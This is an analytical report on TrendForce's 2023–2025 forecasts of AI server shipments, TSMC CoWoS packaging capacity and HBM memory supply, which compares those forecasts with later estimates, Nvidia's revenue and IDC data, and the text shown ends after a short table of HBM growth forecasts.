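# TrendForce's forecasts of AI server shipments, CoWoS packaging and HBM memory, 2023–2025

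## What TrendForce counts and how it publishes its forecasts

TrendForce is a market-research and consulting firm in Taipei that follows the electronics supply chain, from memory chips to display panels and solar modules. Between 2023 and 2025 it published forecasts of how many AI servers manufacturers would ship, how much capacity the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have for a packaging method called CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the memory makers could supply. A shortage of any of these can limit the supply of AI computing power. The manufacturers disclose only some of the numbers, so journalists, investors and people who forecast AI progress often rely on TrendForce's estimates.

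### The firm, its reports and its methods

TrendForce began as DRAMeXchange, an online platform for memory market data that Kevin Lin founded in 2000. It later added divisions for displays, LEDs and green energy, and in 2015 it bought the Topology Research Institute to widen its range (TrendForce, 2020). According to TrendForce's *About Us*, it has more than 200 staff, and over 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies.

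TrendForce's *Semiconductor* catalogue offers paying clients an AI server package with a bulletin every two weeks and a report and datasheet every quarter. The datasheet splits shipments by chip, by supplier, and between high-end servers for training AI models and cheaper ones for running them. A separate HBM package covers wafer capacity, price per gigabit, revenue by supplier and the amount of memory each AI chip uses. The server bulletin alone costs USD 7,700 a year in that catalogue and USD 11,000 in another version, which also advertises medium- to long-term forecasts of AI chips and servers.

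Everyone else gets the press releases, which are free, about a page long, and built around one or two headline numbers. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* is typical. It gives a total for the year, a growth rate, a rough market share for Nvidia (60–70%), some reasons for the growth, and a sales contact's address. It has no quarterly figures or breakdown by model. An outsider therefore sees the total without the assumptions behind it, and cannot tell which assumptions changed when TrendForce revises the total.

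TrendForce describes its methods only in outline. It collects data directly from large equipment makers, contract manufacturers and component suppliers, combines this with secondary sources, and builds models around production capacity and manufacturing technology. Its memory division gives more detail in DRAMeXchange's *Methodology*, which describes surveys of memory makers' output by product and density. The division checks these against wafer starts, yields (the share of chips that work), inventories and investment plans, and interviews buyers and traders about demand. This gives some reason to expect better information on memory, where TrendForce has surveyed the makers for two decades, than on newer subjects. But TrendForce does not publish how many firms answer or what it does when a supplier and a buyer disagree.

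TrendForce also publishes no error ranges for these forecasts and no scores for its past ones. It sometimes forecasts a range, but these ranges are not margins of error. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), for example, raised the forecast for growth in conventional memory prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 8–13% to 18–23%. The two ranges do not overlap, and neither came with a probability.

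In the same release, TrendForce gave the old forecast beside the new one, which is good practice. It also announces some AI server revisions openly. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) covers one from August 2026. Outsiders occasionally check predictions too. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note* graded seven semiconductor predictions from late 2025 after six months and counted five as correct, including TrendForce's call on a memory shortage, but seven predictions from several firms are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy. The remaining way to check a forecast is to compare it with a company's accounts, another firm's estimate, or the figure TrendForce itself gave once the year was over. That last figure, called a later estimate below, is still an estimate, and if TrendForce's view of the market is skewed, both it and the forecast may be skewed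 in the same way.

### From processor die to customer

All three forecasts describe stages in the production chain for AI accelerators, the chips that do the main computation for AI. An accelerator can be a graphics processor (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100, or an ASIC, a chip that a cloud company has designed for its own workloads.

A chip foundry makes the processor die, the small rectangle of silicon that does the calculating. Meanwhile, a memory maker (SK hynix, Samsung or Micron) makes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks them, with vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) running through the stack. These stacks are HBM, and an H100 carries up to 80 gigabytes of it.

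CoWoS joins the processor dies to the memory stacks. TechPowerUp's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023), a reprint of a TrendForce release, divides the process into two stages. In the first, chip on wafer, TSMC places the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that lets them exchange data quickly. In the second, on substrate, solder bumps attach that assembly to a base that connects it to the rest of the system. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, the method has been in volume production since 2012, so the technique was already mature by 2023 and the shortage that year was of production lines.

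The finished package goes onto a circuit board, and a server maker adds networking, storage and power supplies before shipping the machine to a cloud company or another buyer. Nvidia can make its sale at several points in this process. According to NVIDIA's *Business*, the company sells complete racks, subsystems or single modules, and its direct customers include server makers and distributors as well as end users. It may therefore book revenue for a module well before anyone counts the server that contains it.

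An accelerator needs every one of these parts, so the scarcest part sets the total:

accelerators = min(processor dies available, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, CoWoS wafers × good packages per wafer, …)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some month there are enough dies for 100,000 accelerators, enough HBM for 80,000 and enough CoWoS capacity for 60,000. The industry can finish 60,000. If TSMC raises its CoWoS capacity by 50%, packaging could handle 90,000, but output rises only 33%, to 80,000, because the memory runs out. More HBM would have added nothing before the packaging expansion, but would add up to 10,000 accelerators after it. The limiting factor can change from one quarter to the next, and sometimes two limits are close together. In early 2024, for example, TrendForce blamed the shortage on both CoWoS and the slow production of HBM, according to TechPowerUp's *HBM3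 Initially Exclusively Supplied by SK Hynix*.

In practice, the limits are looser than the formula implies. Firms hold stocks that can cover a month of poor supply, and in June 2023 TrendForce thought Nvidia might turn to Amkor or Samsung for packaging if TSMC ran short. AI servers are also a broader group than the CoWoS and HBM forecasts cover. Some use cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM, and a CoWoS shortage does not limit all of them equally.

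Forecasting is possible because expanding HBM capacity takes a long time. In *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (August 2023), TrendForce estimated that expanding TSV lines takes 9 to 12 months, including equipment delivery and testing. It expected most of the new HBM capacity to be ready by the second quarter of 2024. To meet the end of that quarter, memory makers had to commit between about June and September 2023. According to TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), an HBM wafer takes more than two quarters from start to final packaging, so a wafer started in July 2024 would become a usable stack in 2025. The two delays need not add up in full, because a memory maker can start DRAM wafers before the new TSV line is ready. Even so, well over a year can pass between a decision to expand and the use of the added memory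 in servers.

Buyers have to order early for the same reason. By March 2024, TrendForce had learned that customers had already placed most of their HBM orders for the year and could cancel only if the memory failed validation (the buyer's tests of whether it works with the chip). TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Demand* mentions waits of 36 to 52 weeks during 2023 for H100 servers, which are further down the supply chain.

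An analyst who knows the orders and the expansion plans knows a lot about the next year, and TrendForce based its August 2023 HBM forecast on expansion plans. But both plans and orders can mislead. TrendForce warned in the same release that buyers who expect a shortage may ask for more than they need. Waits can also shrink quickly, as they did for the H100, where the delay had fallen to three or four months by February 2024.

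### The units

TrendForce counts AI servers by the number of machines shipped. Since May 2023 it has defined an AI server as any server with GPUs, ASICs or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure). Its earlier counts used a different definition. The count doesn't reflect the size of each machine, which varies widely. TrendForce says cloud AI servers carry four to eight GPUs and smaller "edge" servers two to four. Nvidia has since introduced a design that links 72 GPUs in one system, which an analyst could reasonably count as one machine or as many.

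Totals from different firms are hard to compare for similar reasons. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million AI servers for 2027. Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute expects 5.4 million, according to *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (Lee, 2026). Some of the 16% gap may come from disagreement about demand and some from different definitions of an AI server, but the two cannot be separated using the totals alone.

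For longer periods, TrendForce often uses a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly growth that would lead from the first value to the last. In May 2023 it expected AI server shipments to grow 29% a year from 2022 to 2026, which would multiply them by about 2.8.

TrendForce gives packaging capacity in wafers a month, with "40K" standing for 40,000. This is the most the lines could process a month at a given time, usually the end of a year, while wafers a year measures how many they actually processed. The difference matters a lot when capacity is growing fast, as an invented factory shows. Its capacity starts at 10,000 wafers a month and rises evenly within each year, and it always runs at full load.

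| Year | Year-end capacity (wafers a month) | Growth | Annual output (wafers) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20% | 132,000 | – |
| 2 | 24,000 | 100% | 216,000 | 64% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 25% | 324,000 | 50% |

In year 2 the factory doubles its capacity, but output grows by only 64% because capacity averages 18,000 wafers a month over the year. Multiplying the year-end capacity by twelve would give 288,000 wafers, a third too many. In year 3 capacity grows by only 25%, but output grows by 50% because the lines added during year 2 now run for the full year. If all of year 2's new lines had opened on 1 October, output that year would have been 180,000 wafers, up just 36%.

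TrendForce's CoWoS growth rates usually compare monthly capacity at the end of a year with monthly capacity a year earlier. *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity*, for instance, gives an increase of 150% for 2024. This is the rise in monthly capacity by the end of the year, not a forecast that TSMC would package 150% more wafers during 2024.

For HBM the usual unit is bit supply, the total storage capacity of the memory produced. Eight gigabits (Gb) make one gigabyte (GB), so a stack of eight 24 Gb dies holds 24 GB. SemiAnalysis' *memory model*, a rival product, sets out the steps for converting wafers to bits. The size and density of the die determine how many bits fit on a wafer, and the yield determines how many of those bits are usable. TrendForce put HBM dies at 35–45% larger than dies of the same capacity for DDR5, the standard server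 memory, and HBM's yield at 20–30% lower. If that yield gap is relative rather than in percentage points, an HBM wafer gives only about half to three-fifths as many usable bits as a DDR5 wafer.

Revenue forecasts also depend on price. In August 2023 TrendForce expected HBM bit supply to grow by 105% in 2024 and HBM revenue by 127%. If suppliers sold everything they made, the average price per bit would have to rise by about 11%, which TrendForce attributed to a shift towards HBM3, a newer and more expensive generation. All these measures can appear in one press release. In March 2024 TrendForce forecast that HBM would take 14% of DRAM wafer capacity by the end of the year, that its bit supply would grow by around 260% over the year, and that its share of DRAM revenue would reach 20.1%. "HBM's share", quoted from that release without the unit, could therefore mean either 14% or 20%.

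### Press releases and TrendForce News

TrendForce's website has two kinds of page that look alike but have different origins. The Press Center publishes forecasts by TrendForce's own analysts. The titles listed in TrendForce's *Press Center* end in "Says TrendForce", and the text sometimes names the analyst responsible. Trade sites and wire services reprint these releases, often word for word, and a reprint is as good a record of the forecast as the original.

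TrendForce News is a separate service that began in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Why subscribe?*. A notice on its articles says that it "operates independently from our research team" and selects semiconductor and technology news. Much of what it publishes comes from other media. One example is TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024), published that October. TSMC announced the doubling on an earnings call. The wafer counts (35,000 to 40,000 a month in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025) come from MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news outlet that cited unnamed people in the supply chain. None of these numbers is a TrendForce forecast, and a note at the end of the article credits MoneyDJ.

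Readers can easily record the 80,000-wafer figure as TrendForce's own because the article appears on TrendForce's website under its name. The article's figure for 2024 is also close to the nearly 40,000 that TrendForce's analysts had published in April of that year, so the mistake raises no suspicion. Someone who later checks TrendForce's record then credits or blames its analysts for a number that came from MoneyDJ's sources. They may also take the two similar figures for 2024 as a sign that TrendForce kept its estimate steady, when the figures come from two separate reports.

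TrendForce's own forecasts can be hard to tell apart from figures that its news service has relayed. Its 2024 press releases refer readers to the News pages for "additional insights from TrendForce analysts", which is hard to reconcile with the notice about independence. Older posts under the News address include genuine "Says TrendForce" forecasts, so the web address is not a reliable guide. TrendForce tells journalists how to cite the company and each of its research divisions, but offers no separate wording for relayed figures. The "[News]" tag before a headline and the credit at the foot of the article are more reliable signs.

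## AI server forecasts compared with shipments and Nvidia's revenue

No audited count of AI servers exists, so TrendForce's unit forecasts can only be compared with other estimates, including its own later ones. The table lists the forecasts by publication date. Most are growth rates, so the last column gives unit equivalents, calculated by starting from 1.18 million servers in 2023 and applying TrendForce's most recent rate for each year in turn.

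| Published | For | TrendForce's figure | AI servers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2023 | +8% | narrower definition |
| April 2023 | 2023 | +15.4% | probably narrower definition |
| May 2023 | 2023 | +38.4%, nearly 1.2 million | 1.18 |
| February 2024 | 2024 | 12.1% of 13.654 million servers | 1.65 |
| July 2024 | 2024 | +41.5%, 1.67 million | 1.67 |
| January 2025 | 2024 | +46% (later estimate) | 1.72 |
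| January 2025 | 2025 | nearly +28% | 2.21 |
| February 2025 | 2025 | +20–25%, nearly +28% or nearly +35% | 2.07–2.15, 2.21 or 2.33 |
| July 2025 | 2025 | +24.3% | 2.14 |
| October 2025 | 2025 | about +24% | 2.14 |
| October 2025 | 2026 | more than +20% | 2.56 |
| January 2026 | 2026 | more than +28% | 2.73 |
| April 2026 | 2026 | about +28% | 2.73 |
| August 2026 | 2026 | nearly +31% | 2.80 |

### The change of definition in 2023

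TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2023 from 8% to 38.4% in less than three months, but it also changed which servers it counted. TrendForce's *Shipments of AI Servers Will Climb at CAGR of 10.8%* (March 2023) counted servers with general-purpose GPUs, which made up almost 1% of all servers shipped in 2022. In May, TrendForce also included servers with FPGAs and ASICs, and it expected AI servers to make up nearly 9% of shipments in 2023. Clarke's *AI server shipments to leap up 40% in 2023* gives the figures behind the May forecast: 855,000 servers in 2022, 1.18 million in 2023 and 2.37 million in 2026.

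If the world bought 13 to 14 million servers of all kinds in 2022, "almost 1%" means fewer than 140,000 AI servers, about a sixth of the May figure for the same year. In the March release, TrendForce expected Microsoft to need about 25,000 AI servers in 2023, which fits the smaller count. That is roughly a sixth of the March category, a plausible share for one of four American cloud companies that together bought 66% of it in 2022, but only 2% of the May category.

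Adding FPGAs and ASICs explains only part of the jump. In May TrendForce put Nvidia's share of the AI server market at 60–70%, or about 700,000 to 830,000 servers, which is still about five times the March total. The May count must therefore include many GPU servers that the March count left out, probably ones with cheaper GPUs.

The April forecast seems to use the same definition of AI servers as the March one. *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix’s Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023* (Liu and Ju, 2023) described Nvidia's AI servers as machines with four or eight high-end graphics cards. The increase from 8% to 15.4% was therefore probably a real revision, while the increase from 15.4% to 38.4% reflects both a revision and a change in definition.

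The March forecast still looks too low, though. In May TrendForce also predicted that shipments of servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100, its best GPUs at the time, would grow about 50%. The March category was fairly similar but also included AMD's GPUs. In this closest available comparison, TrendForce's forecast rose from 8% to about 50%, a bigger change than the one in the headline rates.

The May release has a second problem. The copy that TrendForce sent out through Business Wire gives a growth rate of 22% a year from 2022 to 2026, while the copy now on TrendForce's own site gives 29%. The unit figures settle which is right:

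(2,370,000 ÷ 855,000)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 29%

At the 22% annual growth rate given in the wire copy, shipments would reach 1.89 million in 2026, about 20% below the forecast in TrendForce's chart.

### How the unit forecasts held up

TrendForce's later figures for 2023 match its May forecast almost exactly. *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024) puts 2024 shipments at 1.67 million, up 41.5%, which implies 1.18 million for 2023. The published numbers don't show whether the May forecast was very accurate or TrendForce never recounted the year.

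TrendForce's forecasts for 2024 were close to its later estimate. In February, *Global Server Shipments Expected to Increase by 2.05% in 2024* (2024) forecast AI servers' share of all servers, which works out to 1.65 million AI servers. *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025) later put 2024 growth at 46%, which implies 1.72 million. Compared with that estimate, the February forecast was about 4% too low and the July forecast about 3% too low.

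TrendForce published three scenarios for AI server shipment growth in 2025, as well as a single forecast. In its *AI Server Growth in 2025 Faces Uncertainties* (2025), the base case of nearly 28% assumed higher capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. The worst case, 20–25%, combined stricter US limits on chip exports to China, delays to Nvidia's new rack-sized systems, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with cheaper models, which might reduce customers' reliance on high-end chips. The optimistic case, nearly 35%, assumed supportive policies in the US and China and faster purchases of ASIC servers. TrendForce ranked the base case as most probable and the worst case second, but gave no probabilities. Growth of 26% or 31% would not fit any of the three scenarios.

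The growth forecast then fell into the worst-case range. In July, TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* lowered it to 24.3%. In October, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) lowered it again, to about 24%, because of restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and minor delays to two new Nvidia products. Two of the three risks named in February had occurred, and TrendForce did not attribute either cut to DeepSeek. In units, the January forecast was only about 3% higher than the October one.

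That October figure is still a forecast, made with two months of the year left. TrendForce's releases of January, April and August 2026 give growth rates for 2026 but no final figure for 2025, so there is no later estimate to compare with the forecasts. The chained total of 2.14 million AI servers is consistent with TrendForce's other numbers. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-4Q24* (2024) put total server shipments in 2024 at 13.7 million, and in July 2025 TrendForce expected about 5% more in 2025. On those figures, AI servers would be about 15% of all servers shipped in 2025, close to the share TrendForce forecast in January 2025.

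These units allow a test of the long-range forecast of May 2023. The 2024 and 2025 values in its column are interpolated between the two known points, assuming constant growth of 26% a year.

| Year | May 2023 path (millions) | Chained from later rates (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0% |
| 2024 | 1.49 | 1.72 | +16% |
| 2025 | 1.88 | 2.14 | +14% |
| 2026 | 2.37 | 2.80 | +18% |

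An error of 18% over more than three years is small for a market that changed as much as this one did. Part of the reason is that server shipments respond only weakly to spending on them. In January 2026, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) forecast that the five largest North American cloud companies would raise capital spending by 40%. By August, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) forecast a rise of about 90% for nine companies, with the same five accounting for nearly nine-tenths of the total. The forecast for spending growth had more than doubled, while the forecast for growth in AI server shipments had risen by about three percentage points.

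### Units, value and Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's reported revenue is firmer evidence than any of these estimates, but it measures sales rather than server shipments. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, covers nearly the same period as calendar 2024. The offset of about a month matters a little when sales are growing fast. If January brought in a third of each January quarter's revenue, revenue for calendar 2024 would be about 5% lower than for fiscal 2025.

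NVIDIA (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $115.2 billion for fiscal 2025, up 142%, which implies about $47.6 billion for fiscal 2024. NVIDIA (2026) reported $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026. The table lists these results beside TrendForce's estimates.

| Calendar year | AI servers | Value of AI servers | Nvidia data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.18 million | $111 billion | $47.6 billion |
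| 2024 | 1.72 million (+46%) | $205 billion (+85%) | $115.2 billion (+142%) |
| 2025 | 2.14 million (+24%) | $303 billion (+48%) | $193.7 billion (+68%) |

In July 2024 TrendForce forecast that AI servers would be worth more than $187 billion that year, up 69%, which implies $111 billion for 2023. In January 2025 it raised the 2024 figure to $205 billion and forecast $298 billion for 2025. The 85% growth for 2024 in the table assumes that its estimate for 2023 stayed the same. By October 2025 it expected growth of almost 48% for the year, or about $303 billion, even though it had cut its unit forecast in the meantime.

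Over the two years, the number of servers grew by a factor of 1.8, their value by 2.7 and Nvidia's revenue by 4.1. Nvidia's market share explains little of the difference in growth, since TrendForce put it at 60–70% in 2023, around 64% in 2024 and about 70% in 2025. Most of the difference must come from Nvidia earning more per server.

Higher prices were probably the main cause in 2024. TrendForce estimated in May 2023 that the H100 and its Chinese-market version sold for 2 to 2.5 times as much as the A100 generation they were replacing. At the A100 price of about $10,000 that Clarke reports, an eight-GPU server would contain $80,000 of A100s or $160,000 to $200,000 of H100s, but TrendForce would count one server either way. Nvidia's revenue per AI server of any make rose by about 66% in 2024, roughly as expected from a partial switch to the H100.

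Revenue also depends on the number of chips per server. For 2023, TrendForce expected AI chip shipments to grow by 46% and AI server shipments by 38.4%, which implies about 5% more chips per server. A shift from small edge servers to large training servers would also raise revenue without changing the number of servers shipped.

Nvidia also sells the switches and links that connect GPUs to each other. This networking equipment adds to its data-centre revenue but not to the number of servers. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that networking revenue rose by 142% in fiscal 2026, mostly because of NVLink, the connections inside Nvidia's new racks. AllInvestView's *NVIDIA Corporation Earnings Recaps* (2026) puts networking revenue at $31 billion. If that rounded figure is right, networking supplied nearly a quarter of the year's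 increase in data-centre revenue, and the rest of data-centre revenue grew by about 59%, still far more than the 24% growth in servers.

### How many servers are in a rack?

Rack-sized systems make it unclear what counts as one server. Supermicro sells a single rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs under the name "SuperServer" (*SuperServer SRS-GB300-NVL72*). TweakTown describes a similar rack as 18 servers, or four GPUs per server, and prices the rack at around $3 million. An article relayed by TrendForce News gives a price of $2–3 million per "server", so the word must mean a rack there. TrendForce does not explain which count it uses in its own forecasts.

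Reportify's *11 月 GB NVL72 机柜情况* (2025) reproduces a Morgan Stanley forecast of 27,300 NVL72 racks for 2025. These would be about 1% of TrendForce's total for the year if each rack counted as one server, but 23%, or 491,000 servers, if each counted as 18.

TrendForce's scenarios suggest that it counts the servers inside each rack. It named rack delays among three reasons why growth might fall 3 to 8 points below the base case. If each rack counted as one server, all the racks expected in 2025 would add only 1.6 points, and a delay to some of them would hardly matter. But if TrendForce counts the servers inside, those servers alone would exceed the entire increase in AI servers in 2025, about 413,000, and shipments of everything else would have to fall. This could have happened if buyers replaced eight-GPU servers with racks, although TrendForce also expected Amazon to double its shipments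 of in-house chips that year. The counting method will matter more as racks spread, because TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks will be worth more than $710 billion in 2027.

Other firms' totals don't resolve it. For 2026, Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026) gives a DIGITIMES forecast of more than 2.5 million AI servers, of which 2.37 million are high-end machines with HBM. That total is not far from the 2.80 million implied by TrendForce's rates, but DIGITIMES expects its high-end group to grow by 56%. The Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute forecasts a rise of 17.8% for 2027, according to Lee, which implies about 4.6 million servers in 2026. The gap between that figure and the other two is too wide to come from disagreement about demand alone.

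### IDC's server data

IDC, an American market-research firm, tracks server vendors' revenue every quarter. Its categories differ from TrendForce's. It separates servers with GPUs from those with FPGAs or ASICs, and counts a server as non-accelerated if the customer installs the accelerator later.

TrendForce and IDC disagree most about 2024. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025) put the whole server market at $235.7 billion, with more than half from GPU servers. TrendForce's figure was $306 billion, 30% higher. IDC's later releases imply 2024 totals closer to TrendForce's, at $246 billion in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) and about $254 billion in *Servers Market Insights* (2026).

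For 2025, IDC's and TrendForce's totals for the server market are closer, but their growth rates still differ widely. IDC's latest figure is $453.5 billion, up 78%. In January 2025, TrendForce forecast that AI servers would be worth $298 billion and make up over 70% of the market, which implies a total of no more than $426 billion and growth of at most 39%. Its forecast that the value of AI servers would grow by 48% looks better. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) puts growth in GPU server revenue at 49.4% for that quarter, and IDC's figure for the fourth quarter is 59.1%.

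IDC's data also confirm that price has driven much of the growth. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) found in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* that shipments of GPU servers fell by 10.8% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but their average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200, so revenue from them still grew by 28%. The fall in shipments seems inconsistent with TrendForce's forecast of nearly 31% more AI servers in 2026, but that forecast covers the full year and includes ASIC servers. In IDC's data, revenue from servers with ASICs or FPGAs more than tripled.

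Even revenue figures from different sources can be hard to reconcile. IDC valued all GPU servers sold between April and June 2026 at $87.4 billion. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion, up 117%, for the quarter that ended on 26 July, so Nvidia's revenue alone exceeded IDC's figure for all GPU servers. Some of the difference arises because Nvidia's figure includes networking and covers a later quarter. The lag between Nvidia's sales and the completion of the servers may account for more. DIGITIMES warned in November 2026 that North American data centres short of power had built up large stocks of unfinished systems.

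## Forecasts of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply

TrendForce's forecasts of 2024 AI server shipments came within about 4% of its later estimate, but its early forecasts of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply for that year were much further off. In June 2023, it expected less than half the CoWoS capacity that it forecast ten months later, and perhaps a quarter of the HBM that the industry produced.

### CoWoS capacity in 2023 and 2024

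The table lists TrendForce's own CoWoS forecasts. The last column converts them to year-end capacity, using 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 as the base for the 2025 figures.

| Published | TrendForce's figure | Year-end capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 12,000 by end of 2023; advanced packaging +30–40% in 2024 | 2024: 15,600–16,800 |
| April 2024 | nearly 40,000 by end of 2024 (+150%); nearly double in 2025 | 2025: just under 80,000 |
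| May 2024 | +150% in 2024; over +70% in 2025 | 2025: over 68,000 |
| July 2024 | 550,000–600,000 "units" by end of 2025, nearly +80% | 2025: up to 72,000 |
| January 2025 | capacity to double in 2025 | 2025: about 80,000 |
| March 2025 | demand to double in 2025 | not a capacity forecast |

The June 2023 release gave no CoWoS figure for the end of 2024. If CoWoS capacity grew from 12,000 wafers a month at the rate forecast for advanced packaging in general, it would be 15,600 to 16,800 by then. The April 2024 forecast for the same date was about two and a half times as high.

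Part of the error in TrendForce's June forecast was its starting point. An increase of 150% to nearly 40,000 implies that TSMC had capacity for about 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, a third more than TrendForce had expected. On that later estimate, TSMC had already reached the level that the June forecast implied for the end of 2024. The larger part of the error was the growth rate for 2024. TechPowerUp's copy of the June release links the 30–40% growth to the readiness of equipment, but TSMC was preparing to expand much faster. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reports that during 2023 the company announced plans to more than double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024.

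TSMC has published growth rates for CoWoS capacity but no wafer counts, so nobody can directly check TrendForce's April figure of 40,000 wafers a month. In October 2024 TSMC said its capacity was doubling that year, according to TechPowerUp. Doubling from a base of 16,000 wafers a month would give 32,000. MoneyDJ's sources put the figure at 35,000 to 40,000. Citi Research estimated 30,000 to 40,000 for late 2024, according to the trade site SemiMedia. TrendForce's April figure is at the top of these ranges and may be somewhat too high. The June 2023 figure is far below all of them.

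TSMC also underestimated its own expansion. In May 2024 it planned to grow CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026, which would quadruple it in three years. By October it expected to double capacity in both 2024 and 2025, quadrupling it in two years instead. Even a forecast based on TSMC's exact plans in May would have needed revision five months later.

### CoWoS capacity in 2025

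TrendForce's July 2024 forecast is the hardest of its 2025 forecasts to interpret, because TrendForce did not define the "units" in its figure of 550,000. They can't be wafers a month, since 550,000 would be about 14 times the capacity TrendForce expected for the end of 2024. They can't be finished accelerators either, because TrendForce had reported in April that shipments of one Nvidia product, the GB200, might reach the millions by 2025.

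The figure of 550,000–600,000 fits well as a count of wafers a year. Growth of 80% to that level implies 306,000–333,000 wafers in 2024, close to the 336,000 that a factory could process that year if its capacity rose evenly from 16,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES Research also used annual figures of a similar size. It expected Nvidia alone to need 380,000 wafers in 2025 for CoWoS-L, the newer version of the process used for Blackwell chips, according to Weng's *Global CoWoS and CoWoS-like packaging capacity demand to surge 113% on year*.

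The July figure averages 46,000–50,000 wafers a month over the year. If capacity rose evenly from 40,000, it would end 2025 at 52,000–60,000. That is still lower than the 68,000 or more implied by TrendForce's *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* two months earlier. Either TrendForce had become more cautious or it expected most of the new lines to open late in the year.

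Journalists have credited another forecast for the end of 2025, 75,000–80,000 wafers a month, to different sources. MoneyDJ published the upper figure in October 2024. On 2 January 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) gave the lower figure and credited Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. A day later, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) gave the full range and credited TrendForce. In February, SemiMedia's *TSMC’s CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) gave the same range but credited unnamed industry sources.

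SemiMedia's January article is therefore the earliest of these to give the range, and the only one to attribute it to TrendForce. TrendForce's analysts may well have supplied it, since doubling nearly 40,000 gives almost the same figure. But the public summary of TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025* (2025), dated 7 January, forecasts that capacity will double without giving a wafer count. It is safer to cite the doubling as TrendForce's forecast and the wafer range as SemiMedia's report of a TrendForce forecast.

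The range seems to have been about right. Commercial Times, another Taiwanese newspaper, later put TSMC's then-current capacity at 75,000–80,000 and expected 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce News. Among the outside forecasts for the end of 2025, DIGITIMES's "over 65,000" was low and Citi's 90,000–100,000 was high, while IDC (2024) expected CoWoS production to double. TrendForce's forecasts of April 2024 and January 2025 were both close. However, TrendForce and the Taiwanese newspapers may rely on the same equipment suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If capacity doubled twice from 16,000, in line with TSMC's own statement, it would reach only 64,000.

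TSMC adjusted its CoWoS capacity in early 2025. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) attributed the cuts to customers who had earlier booked more capacity than they needed, not to a fall in demand for AI chips. TrendForce still expected total CoWoS demand to double that year, with Nvidia accounting for more than 60% of it, and found TSMC's expansion plans largely unchanged. Its later report, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026), supports this explanation, describing CoWoS as continuously short since 2023 and forecasting that the shortage would ease only slightly by 2027.

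TSMC's latest growth forecast provides a rough check on the press estimates. According to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), TSMC forecast in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or roughly 19-fold overall. The same article cites an estimate of 120,000–140,000 wafers a month in 2026 and TrendForce's expectation of over 60% more by 2027. Together these give at least 192,000–224,000 wafers a month in 2027. Dividing by 19 gives about 10,000–12,000 in 2022, which is plausible given that TSMC had about 16,000 at the end of 2023.

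### HBM in 2024

TrendForce forecast growth in HBM demand in some releases and growth in HBM supply in others. When quoted together, these forecasts can look like successive revisions of one number.

| Published | Measure | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Demand | 30% |
| August 2023 | Supply | 105% |
| March 2024 | Supply | about 260% |
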